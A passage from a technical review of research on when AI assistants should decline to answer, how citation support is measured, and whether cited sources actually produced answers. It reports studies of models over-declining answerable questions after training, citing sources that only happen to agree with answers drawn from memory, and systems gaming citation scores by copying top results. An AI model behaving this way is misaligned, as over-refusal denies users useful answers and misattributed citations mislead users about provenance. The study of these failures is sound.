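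The collapse didn't happen when the agent first studied 5,000 example searches by a larger model. A fixed reward then produced fewer mistakes but also noticeably fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a reward that depends on the question. They first estimate the success rate *p* on each training question, using a version of the agent that never abstains. The basic reward for declining is then

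1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor, and they treat any success rate below 0.05 as 0.05. With γ at 0.2, declining earns 0.45 on a question the agent almost never gets right, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times out of ten. Answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above about 25%. With γ at 1, that threshold would be 50%.

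During training, the researchers also lower the reward for declining when the agent declines more often than the success rates predict, and raise it when the agent declines less often. The table gives results, in percent of questions, for agents that had studied the example searches.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
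| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| Adjusted by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

With the adjusted reward, the agent lost 2.3 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 15.7 wrong ones. Compared with the fixed reward of 0.2, it made about as many mistakes but gave four more correct answers, so the adjustment improved the trade-off rather than just making the agent more cautious. The experiment covers a single small model, and the test questions came from the same kinds of sets as the training questions. The questions all had known answers, so the results show whether the agent declined when it would have been wrong, not whether it recognized questions that no source could answer.

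### Passages that look relevant

When answers are too open-ended to check against an answer key, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores the replies. If the reward model prefers a fluent guess to a refusal, the assistant will learn to guess. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) tested existing models in this role. On a general benchmark, Ministral-8B preferred the refusal to an unsupported answer in only 30% of cases where the context was insufficient. After preference training, it did so in 78%.

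They also built a legal benchmark from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question with and without the passage containing the answer, and the researchers paired better replies with worse ones. Training Ministral-8B on these pairs and the general ones raised its accuracy at picking the better reply only from 59.3% to 66.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

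Part of the problem was that a reward model could score replies partly by their length. When the context was insufficient, the preferred refusals averaged about 12 tokens and the rejected answers about 104. After the researchers rewrote replies to be more similar in length, training raised accuracy to 84.9%. They had rewritten the test replies too, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten style. The improvement carried over to questions about US housing statutes (54.2% to 70.4%) but much less to US bar exam questions (56.4% to 60.7%). The researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained with these reward models gives better answers.

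The experiment also shows that insufficient context is harder to recognize when a search chooses the passages than when they are chosen at random. When the four answering models received ten randomly chosen passages without the answer, they correctly declined 95.0% of the time. They declined 74.0% of the time when a keyword search chose the passages, and 73.8% and 76.8% of the time when two search methods that match meaning chose them.

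A random passage is plainly useless, but a passage about a neighbouring legal rule has the right vocabulary and may almost apply, so the model has to detect that one particular condition or exception is missing. An assistant with only a shop's exchange policy faces the same difficulty when a customer asks about refunds. This is the usual case, because search engines are designed to find closely related passages. Real searches may be even harder than the cases Franzone and colleagues used, because the researchers removed every passage from the same part of the legal manual as the answer.

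A developer who uses random passages as examples of insufficient evidence will therefore train the model mainly on the easy case. The GRACE experiments are consistent with this. When Zhao and colleagues built half of the training contexts only from supporting passages and the other half only from distractors, the model recognized 59.8% of insufficient HotpotQA contexts, compared with 66.2% with their usual mixture. It was also much worse at quoting the right evidence.

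### Deciding while the model writes

Contrastive decoding with abstention, which Hyuhng Joon Kim and colleagues introduced in *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2025), requires no training. The model predicts the next word twice, once from the question alone and once with the context added. The method uses the uncertainty in each prediction to estimate whether the model's memory or the context contains relevant knowledge. It gives more weight to the more informative source, and steers the model towards abstaining if neither is informative.

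Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 14, 30, 60 and 90 days without the policy, but 95% to 30 days with it. The context is clearly informative, so the assistant answers "30 days". If the uploaded file contains only opening hours, both predictions stay spread out and the assistant declines. If the model already assigns a high probability to 30 days without a policy, it can answer from memory, so this method follows the combined rule.

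A concentrated prediction shows that the model is confident, but the answer can still be wrong. Given last year's policy, the model would predict "60 days" just as confidently. Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant passages can raise a model's stated confidence. If they also concentrate its word predictions, this method will produce an answer when it should decline. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't share, and takes more computation than ordinary answering.

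### Better judgement or just more caution?

Any change that makes a model decline more often will raise its score on unanswerable questions, even if its judgement is no better. Evaluators can check whether its judgement has improved by counting how many good answers it no longer gives.

Thakur and colleagues used *DECLINECRAFT*, the Minecraft benchmark, to compare two Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1 with their base models. The smaller Trust-Align model responded that it lacked the answer to 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. If the base model had reached 89.3% by declining extra questions at random, it would have attempted at most about 17% of the answerable ones, so the training did teach the model something about which questions to decline.

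Even so, the loss is severe, and missing passages explain little of it. The search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so the model must have declined at least 47 in every 100 with that passage in its context. Gemma 4 31B, a newer and much larger model without this training, abstained correctly almost as often and still attempted nearly all of the answerable questions.

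Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along the existing trade-off between correct abstention and attempted answers, without improving on it. All three were on or near the frontier formed by the best combinations that any of the other 40 configurations achieved. Being on the frontier is a weak endorsement, because a model that declined every question would also be on it.

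The developers' own results look better. On the test built for Abstain-R1, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the same training without unanswerable questions produced an accuracy of 67.5%, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Liang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model learned to abstain without sacrificing its other answers.

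Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the penalty for mistakes. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the two versions score almost the same on answerable questions, at 34.8 and 35.5 points per 100, because the version that abstains also makes fewer mistakes. That version does far better on unanswerable questions, so even a few of these would justify the training. A user who doesn't mind wrong guesses would be better off with the version that lacks this training.

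The results probably disagree mainly because developers tend to test on questions similar to their training data. Abstain-R1's refusal rate rose by 58.7 points on its own test but by only 10.1 points on a set it had not trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained a GRACE model on another dataset and tested it on HotpotQA, where its overall accuracy was 78.0%, almost the same as the untrained model's 77.8% with three worked examples. They also tested Trust-Align's 8-billion-parameter version on QASPER, where it flagged 97.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence but correctly answered only 9.7% of the rest. The three worked examples they added to Trust-Align's original prompt may have affected its behaviour, but Thakur and colleagues independently found the same excessive caution.

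The Minecraft comparison may be slightly unfair to Abstain-R1, which learned much of its behaviour from mathematics problems. Thakur and colleagues also changed its prompt template, so they can't separate the template's effect from the training's.

Current evidence suggests that training can improve the trade-off between answering correctly and declining on questions like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar ones it may add little beyond caution. A developer should first see how much a prompt can achieve. When Liang and colleagues gave Abstain-R1's base model five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, its refusal rate rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, which was 85% of the improvement from full training. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 50.4%, about 7 points below the trained model's, so the main reason to train is to preserve correct answers.

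## Whether cited sources support the claims

When an assistant cites a page for a shop's 30-day return window, the citation helps only if the page supports the claim. The page may not exist, may have nothing to do with returns, or may confirm the 30 days but not the free postage that the assistant promised in the same sentence.

### Checking a claim against its source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) sets out a widely used standard called "attributable to identified sources". Roughly, a claim meets the standard if a reader could fairly put "According to this source" in front of it. As with support in general, the claim doesn't have to be true.

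To apply the standard, evaluators split an answer into sentences or smaller claims and check whether the passages cited for each one support it. They can use human judges or a text-entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Each sentence or claim has to make sense on its own, because an evaluator can't check "It must be unworn" without knowing that "it" is the jacket.

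*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) was an early audit of four commercial products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, which answered questions in prose with links to web pages. People checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

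### Citation recall and citation precision

The two percentages are citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support their sentences. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions and uses 100-word passages as sources, which are easier to check than whole web pages.

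Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the entailment model judges that the passages *P* imply the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. If the sentence cites a set of passages *C*, its recall is 1 when *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* has a precision of 1 when the sentence's recall is 1 and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The passage is enough by itself, so φ(*c*, *s*) = 1.
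- The other passages are not enough without it, so φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 0.

Here is the calculation for a three-sentence answer to the customer who bought a jacket on 3 March.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days to return the jacket." | Returns policy, opening hours | 1 | 1, 0 |
| "Your last day is 2 April." | Returns policy, receipt | 1 | 1, 1 |
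| "Return postage is free, and refunds arrive within a week." | Postage page | 0 | 0 |

The opening hours add nothing to the first sentence, so that citation scores 0. The deadline needs both the policy and the date on the receipt, so both citations score 1. The postage page shows that returns are free but doesn't cover the timing of refunds, so the last sentence is unsupported and its citation scores 0. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%.

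The last sentence is half right, but it scores the same as a sentence with an invented source. Splitting it into two claims would give the assistant credit for the postage and raise recall to 3/4. The score therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the answer, and smaller claims show the reader which part lacks support.

ALCE also scores partial support oddly when sources overlap. Suppose the assistant also cites a photo of a shop sign for the deadline, and the sign gives the same 30 days from purchase as the policy. Neither the policy nor the sign is enough alone, but the receipt plus either one is. By the definition above, the policy and the sign now both score 0, and the precision for that sentence falls from 100% to 33% because the assistant cited a second source that agrees with the policy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic method misses partial support and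 so gives lower precision than people do.

### How well automatic checks agree with people

ALCE's averages are close to human ones. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% when scored by the entailment model and 74.7% when scored by people. The model's individual judgements, however, matched people's 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The averages can be close despite these disagreements because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but an assistant deciding whether to hedge a particular sentence has to rely on an individual judgement.

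A developer who optimizes for the automatic score will also overestimate the improvement. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. The automatic score on ASQA rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9.

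Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one system based on GPT-3.5 had a citation precision of 39.5% under ALCE's metric and 72.3% under the paper's own. Its recall barely changed, from 23.7% to 26.1%. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses ALCE's definitions alongside AutoAIS, an automatic version of Rashkin and colleagues' standard that closely resembles citation recall.

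### Assistants answering questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest audit of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing. Attributions were seriously flawed (missing, misleading or wrong) in 31% of answers, and 20% of answers had major factual errors.

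Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, and poor sourcing was the main reason. These figures count whole answers, so an answer can fail because of one bad citation among ten good ones. They can't be compared with ALCE's percentages, which count sentences and citations. Still, the audit shows that sourcing problems were common in products many people use to follow the news.

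### Medical references: invented, mislabelled or irrelevant

Web search has made invented references much rarer. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 cardiology reviews. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

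Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely made up, or fewer than one in 500 of all references. When Topaz and colleagues asked models to supply references from memory, over a third of the responses from 2026 models named papers that the researchers couldn't find. The tasks differ, but a gap that large suggests search largely solves the problem of invented papers.

In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed identifier was valid but belonged to a different article. The check doesn't show that these references cited real papers for claims they never made, which is how Yesil Science describes the error. A reference with the wrong identifier can still name a paper that supports the claim, and a correct identifier doesn't guarantee support. The study's error rates therefore measure the accuracy of the references, and the share of unsupported claims could be higher or lower.

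Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The P value was 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is weak evidence that no difference exists.

Software can catch many of these mistakes. Shin and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model works through a series of checks, on 270 references that experts had already judged. The method detected 60 of the 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. Models seem to need such a procedure. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker, shows that commercial models are poor at catching problems in their own references.

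Replacing bad references can improve a score without improving the evidence. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.) compared six AI systems for medical research and found that between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references were invented. A program that checked and repaired the citations raised the best system's score for citation integrity from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects that the program confirmed only that each replacement existed, not that it was relevant to the claim. This is a serious objection, because a system could pass such a test by attaching any real cardiology paper to any sentence about the heart.

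Invented references have also reached published papers. *Fabricated citations* describes an audit by Topaz's team of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*, they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880, and the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. The true number may be higher because the audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier. An assistant that retrieves one of these papers could repeat its fake reference while citing the paper itself correctly.

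### Reading the source in full

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers, a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. The instructions tell the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims in every answer.

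For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Software looked for each cited source, downloaded web pages and PDFs, and picked out up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. GPT-5-mini then checked whether the reference was correct and whether the text supported the claim. A claim failed if it failed either check.

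One failed claim was that SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, and the model otherwise described it correctly, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only the title and general subject would have accepted the claim.

Averaged over these three subjects, 71% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed without web search and 31% failed with it. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, the figures were 61% and 46%. Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. (Fan and colleagues' headline averages also include programming, where they counted answers with invented packages or functions instead of checking citations.)

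Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for references and content on the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures shows how many claims cited a real source that didn't support them.

| | Reference missing or wrong | Real source, claim not backed | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
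| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all the improvement came from better references. The share of claims with a real but inadequate source hardly changed, whereas it halved for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains the difference, since Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that couldn't open a paper may have read only the abstract, or a few lines of the search results, and written the details from memory or by guessing.

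If that explanation is right, Claude's failure rate is lower partly because it cited pages it could read. This is a sensible habit, although an encyclopedia may leave out the detail a researcher needs. Developers could also give the assistant a tool that opens PDFs, or have it cite a paper only for what it has read.

The failure rates are estimates from an imperfect automatic judge. Two postgraduate students marked more than 120 claims about research papers and agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about content. The automatic judge's verdicts matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older method that uses only the snippets in search results. The difference is only about seven claims, but it is in the expected direction, because snippets often omit the relevant passage. Even the newer judge uses only selected parts of long documents, so it could fail a claim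 that is supported elsewhere in the source.

Another limitation of HalluHard is that its software extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model can't fail on a statement for which it cites nothing. ALCE's citation recall counts an uncited sentence as a failure. Evaluators also need a measure like ALCE's to keep a model from improving its score by citing less.

### Errors that carry over from earlier answers

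In the subjects that required citations, failure rates rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, so repetition may not account for the whole increase.

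This creates a problem for any rule that ties confidence to the context. Once an assistant has guessed "60 days", the guess is part of its context, and a careless check could count it as support when the customer asks again. Software that checks support should therefore use only documents, tool results and what the user has provided, not the assistant's own replies.

Answers about obscure subjects need more checking than answers about imaginary ones. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of the real ones in the training data make models more likely to guess. A corner shop with a handful of online reviews may pose the same risk, because the assistant has just enough information about it to produce a plausible return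 window.

### Using a support check to set confidence

A failed check is a good reason to hedge a claim, but not to remove it automatically. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 claims, its sources support 700 of them, and the checker is right 88% of the time for both supported and unsupported claims. The checker will flag 348 claims, but the sources will support 84 of those, about a quarter. It will pass 652, of which 36 lack support. A second search or a closer reading of the source can clear many of the wrongly flagged claims before the customer sees the answer.

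The assistant's next step depends on how the check failed. If the source doesn't exist, the assistant should drop the citation and look for a real source. If the source exists but doesn't support the claim, searching again may help, and the assistant should hedge or decline if it finds nothing. If the source supports only part of the claim, the assistant should split the sentence. For example, if the source confirms that return postage is free but not how long refunds take, the assistant can state plainly that postage is free and add, "I couldn't find how long refunds take." A general warning on the whole sentence would make the customer doubt the free postage too.

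A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ELI5 questions from memory and then attached the closest matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 18.6% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT answered from retrieved passages. But their citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for the answers from retrieved passages. The retrieved passages had distracted the model, and the correct answers it wrote from memory often resembled none of the passages. The model is old, but its results show that a developer who selects only for citation support can end up with less informative answers.

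If a check fails to confirm that a cited source supports a claim, the assistant's confidence in the claim should hardly change when it is about the capital of France, but should fall sharply when it is about a corner shop's deadline for returns.

An answer can pass a citation check and still be wrong or incomplete. An assistant that answers "60 days" and cites last year's policy gets perfect citation recall and precision, even if the policy has since changed. Gao and colleagues also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the opening of the top search result and citing it, although the copied text often missed much of the answer. A developer who uses citation support to set the assistant's confidence must still estimate how likely the source is to be right and current.

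Passing the check also doesn't show that the model used the source. Fan and colleagues treat a verifiable quotation as evidence that the model drew on the document. This is reasonable for a long and distinctive quotation, but a short answer such as "30 days" will pass just as easily if the model answered from memory and then found a source to cite.

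## Whether the cited source produced the answer

When an assistant answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, it misleads the customer about where the answer came from. This post-rationalization also makes the answer look better confirmed than it is. Suppose the assistant is 60% confident from memory that the answer is 30 days, and a page about the shop is nine times as likely to give that figure if it is correct as if it isn't. If the assistant reads one page before answering and finds "30 days", its confidence should rise to 93%. If it instead keeps searching until some page agrees, it will find one perhaps 99% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Finding one should then raise its confidence only to 62%, even if it cites the same page.

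The risk is greater when the assistant cites pages of uncertain quality than when it cites the shop's own current policy. A reader may take a citation to such a page as a sign that the assistant weighed the evidence.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it faithful if the document was also in the model's context and causally influenced the statement. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document in its context states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document is incorrect. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took the answer from it, and post-rationalized if the model already knew the answer and picked a document that agreed. The faithful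 and post-rationalized citations look identical to a reader.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to attach, so their citations can't be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents as it answers. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change a faithful citation. So they took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again.

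Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random. It cited the document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. That overstates their result, because they measured how often planted words attracted a citation, not how many ordinary citations misstate where the answer came from. They acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

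### Moving a citation with four words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

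Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked, running the same context without the planted words. This made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, all of these passages still received a citation somewhere in the answer, compared with 79–90% after planting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the planted words accounted for 11–20%. For passages that the model had previously ignored, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect.

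Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits two of their three Wikipedia sets, but the combined rate is closer to one in eight. As with Command R+, these are citations that moved when the researchers planted words, so the model's original citation of the passage about Ledger may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge an innocent explanation for some of the moves. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and after planting, the passage it cited did contain the words of the claim.

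They then tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to a previously ignored passage. The last set, RAGTruth, uses web text.

| | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
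| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was significantly better than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is expected, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. But the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a drop from, say, 14% to 11%. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. An agent may cite differently when it has chosen its sources.

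They suggest adding their test to the training reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would at least reward something related to faithfulness, but a model could learn to ignore the end of a passage, where the planted words always appeared. Varying the position of the planted words would reduce that risk.

### Changing the fact in the passages

If a model took a fact from its passages, changing the fact there should change the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, with five passages per question. They picked a number from each answer, usually a year, that also appeared in the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed the claim as coming from the context if the model gave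 the false number and from memory if it repeated the original, and they discarded unclear cases.

In one case, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5 7B still gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three of the passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model faithfully repeated this absurd date with two citations.

The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the Qwen models, it rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The four largest models cited sources for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the context, so a citation does not indicate whether a claim came from memory or the context.

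Small details of such a test can greatly change the result. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change passage titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The result also depended on how much the date was changed.

| False date differs by | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
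| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by 150 years, and a model that does so may well have relied on the passage when the date was plausible. The first row is therefore the best estimate, as Abbas and colleagues recognize.

In 25.7% of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false date from the passages, added the date from its memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong. This is more useful than choosing one of the two dates, and it is close to what the disclosure rule requires in a conflict, though the model was not instructed to do it. Llama did the same in five cases and Qwen2.5 7B in one, but no other model did.

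### When memory and the passage agree

The test has a deeper problem than the choice of dates, because it creates a conflict between the source and the assistant's memory to explain an answer given when the two agreed. Suppose the policy gives 30 days and the assistant also remembers 30 days. If a researcher changes the policy to 45 days and the assistant answers "45", the test counts the original answer as coming from the policy. But the result shows only that the assistant follows the policy when it conflicts with memory. In the original case, the assistant would have answered "30 days" with or without the policy.

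Of the 425 claims that Abbas and colleagues classified for Qwen2.5 7B and checked without passages, the model could produce 220 from memory alone. For 191 of those, it still followed the altered passages. So either source would have been enough for about 45% of all the claims. Asking which one produced the answer may be like asking which of two people lifted a table that each could have lifted alone. The study's low percentages are best read as the share of claims for which memory overrules the passages, and they don't show that the passages produced all the others.

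### Detecting answers from memory

Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim can't expose post-rationalization when the passage does support it. Abbas and colleagues found four entailment models no better than guessing at identifying which claims came from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

They explain this by the logical limit just described, but their own experiment doesn't fit that explanation. They had removed the true number from every passage, so whenever a model answered from memory, the passages it cited contradicted its answer, and a good support check should have caught the claim. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passages contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the context, so a simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models evidently failed to detect a single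 changed number. This is a serious weakness for ordinary citation checking too, because a wrong deadline or dosage often differs from the right one by a single number.

The best of the ten detection methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. If the model is already confident of "1977" without any passages, it may well have answered from memory. A similar comparison over a whole sentence scored only 0.67–0.70, because most of the words in a sentence carry no information about the number. The model's confidence in the number with the passages present was useless, because it is similar whether the model remembered the number or read it in a passage.

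Abbas and colleagues judge even their best detector too weak to act on, because most of the claims it flags are false alarms. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging one from the context, flagging is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are right is more than

1/(1 + *c*).

If a missed claim and a false alarm are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be right for flagging to do more good than harm, and the best share for any model was 45%. At that rate, 100 flags include 45 correct ones and 55 false alarms, a net loss of 10. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false alarm, the same flags give a net gain of 80. So the detector could be worth using where false provenance does real harm and a false alarm only makes a reader check a sound citation. But the gains were large only for Qwen2.5 14B, and for most models they were small or absent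 even with missed claims weighted three to one. The AUROC of 0.79 also depends on giving the detector the number to examine. When it had to find the number itself on Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The detector measures what the model knows, which isn't the same as what it used. Its AUROC was only 0.65 on claims that Qwen2.5 7B could produce without passages.

Methods that remove part of the context and measure the effect on the answer have the same problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) examines four of them. If a policy gives 30 days and the model would give the same answer from memory, removing the policy barely changes the answer, so the policy gets a low score. A page about opening hours also gets a low score, but because it is irrelevant to the question.

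To test this, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They built 1,987 questions whose contexts mixed three passages from that collection with three based on texts the models had not seen. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a scale on which 1 means identical rankings. For Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored only 0.36–0.43, so what the model had learned strongly affected which passages the methods ranked as important. Trinh and colleagues also used the methods' scores to label each passage as familiar or new, and concluded that the methods can't separate the two kinds.

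Reading the model's internal states may work better. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built their examples from Wikipedia so that each answer had only one available source. If a model could name something without the passage, they deleted the name from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise they left it in, so the answer had to come from the passage.

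The best probes scored about 0.95–0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses for both kinds of answer. They were 92–99% accurate on two other question sets. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored 0.65–0.67, so wording explains only part of the probes' success.

In this design, however, every remembered fact is familiar to the model and every fact it reads is unfamiliar, so a probe might learn to detect familiarity rather than the source. Brink and colleagues report that their probes also did well when a passage contradicted the model's memory, which counts against this explanation. But no training example offers the same answer from both sources, so whether a probe can identify the source in that case, the hardest one, remains an open question. A probe also needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models generally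 don't provide.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the process that produces a citation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation after its answer.

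Many parts of the model contributed to the citation, and no single part was enough to produce it. The process appears to start when a name such as "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question. The early layers mark the name in the question, and this mark affects, through later layers, whether the model cites the document. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors, although one would expect it to be if the citation depended on the model having read "Kampala" in the document.

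Van Dort and Heuss could also control citations with little effect on answers. Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening other parts by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. This could help developers put citations in the right places, but it also shows that the number of citations can rise without any change in how much the model relies on its documents.

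The paper concludes that citing may be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies on shallow clues. But it does not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes could overlap more than this suggests. The irrelevant sentences were also about different subjects. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test more directly whether a matching name is enough to trigger a citation.

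### Asking the model where its answer came from

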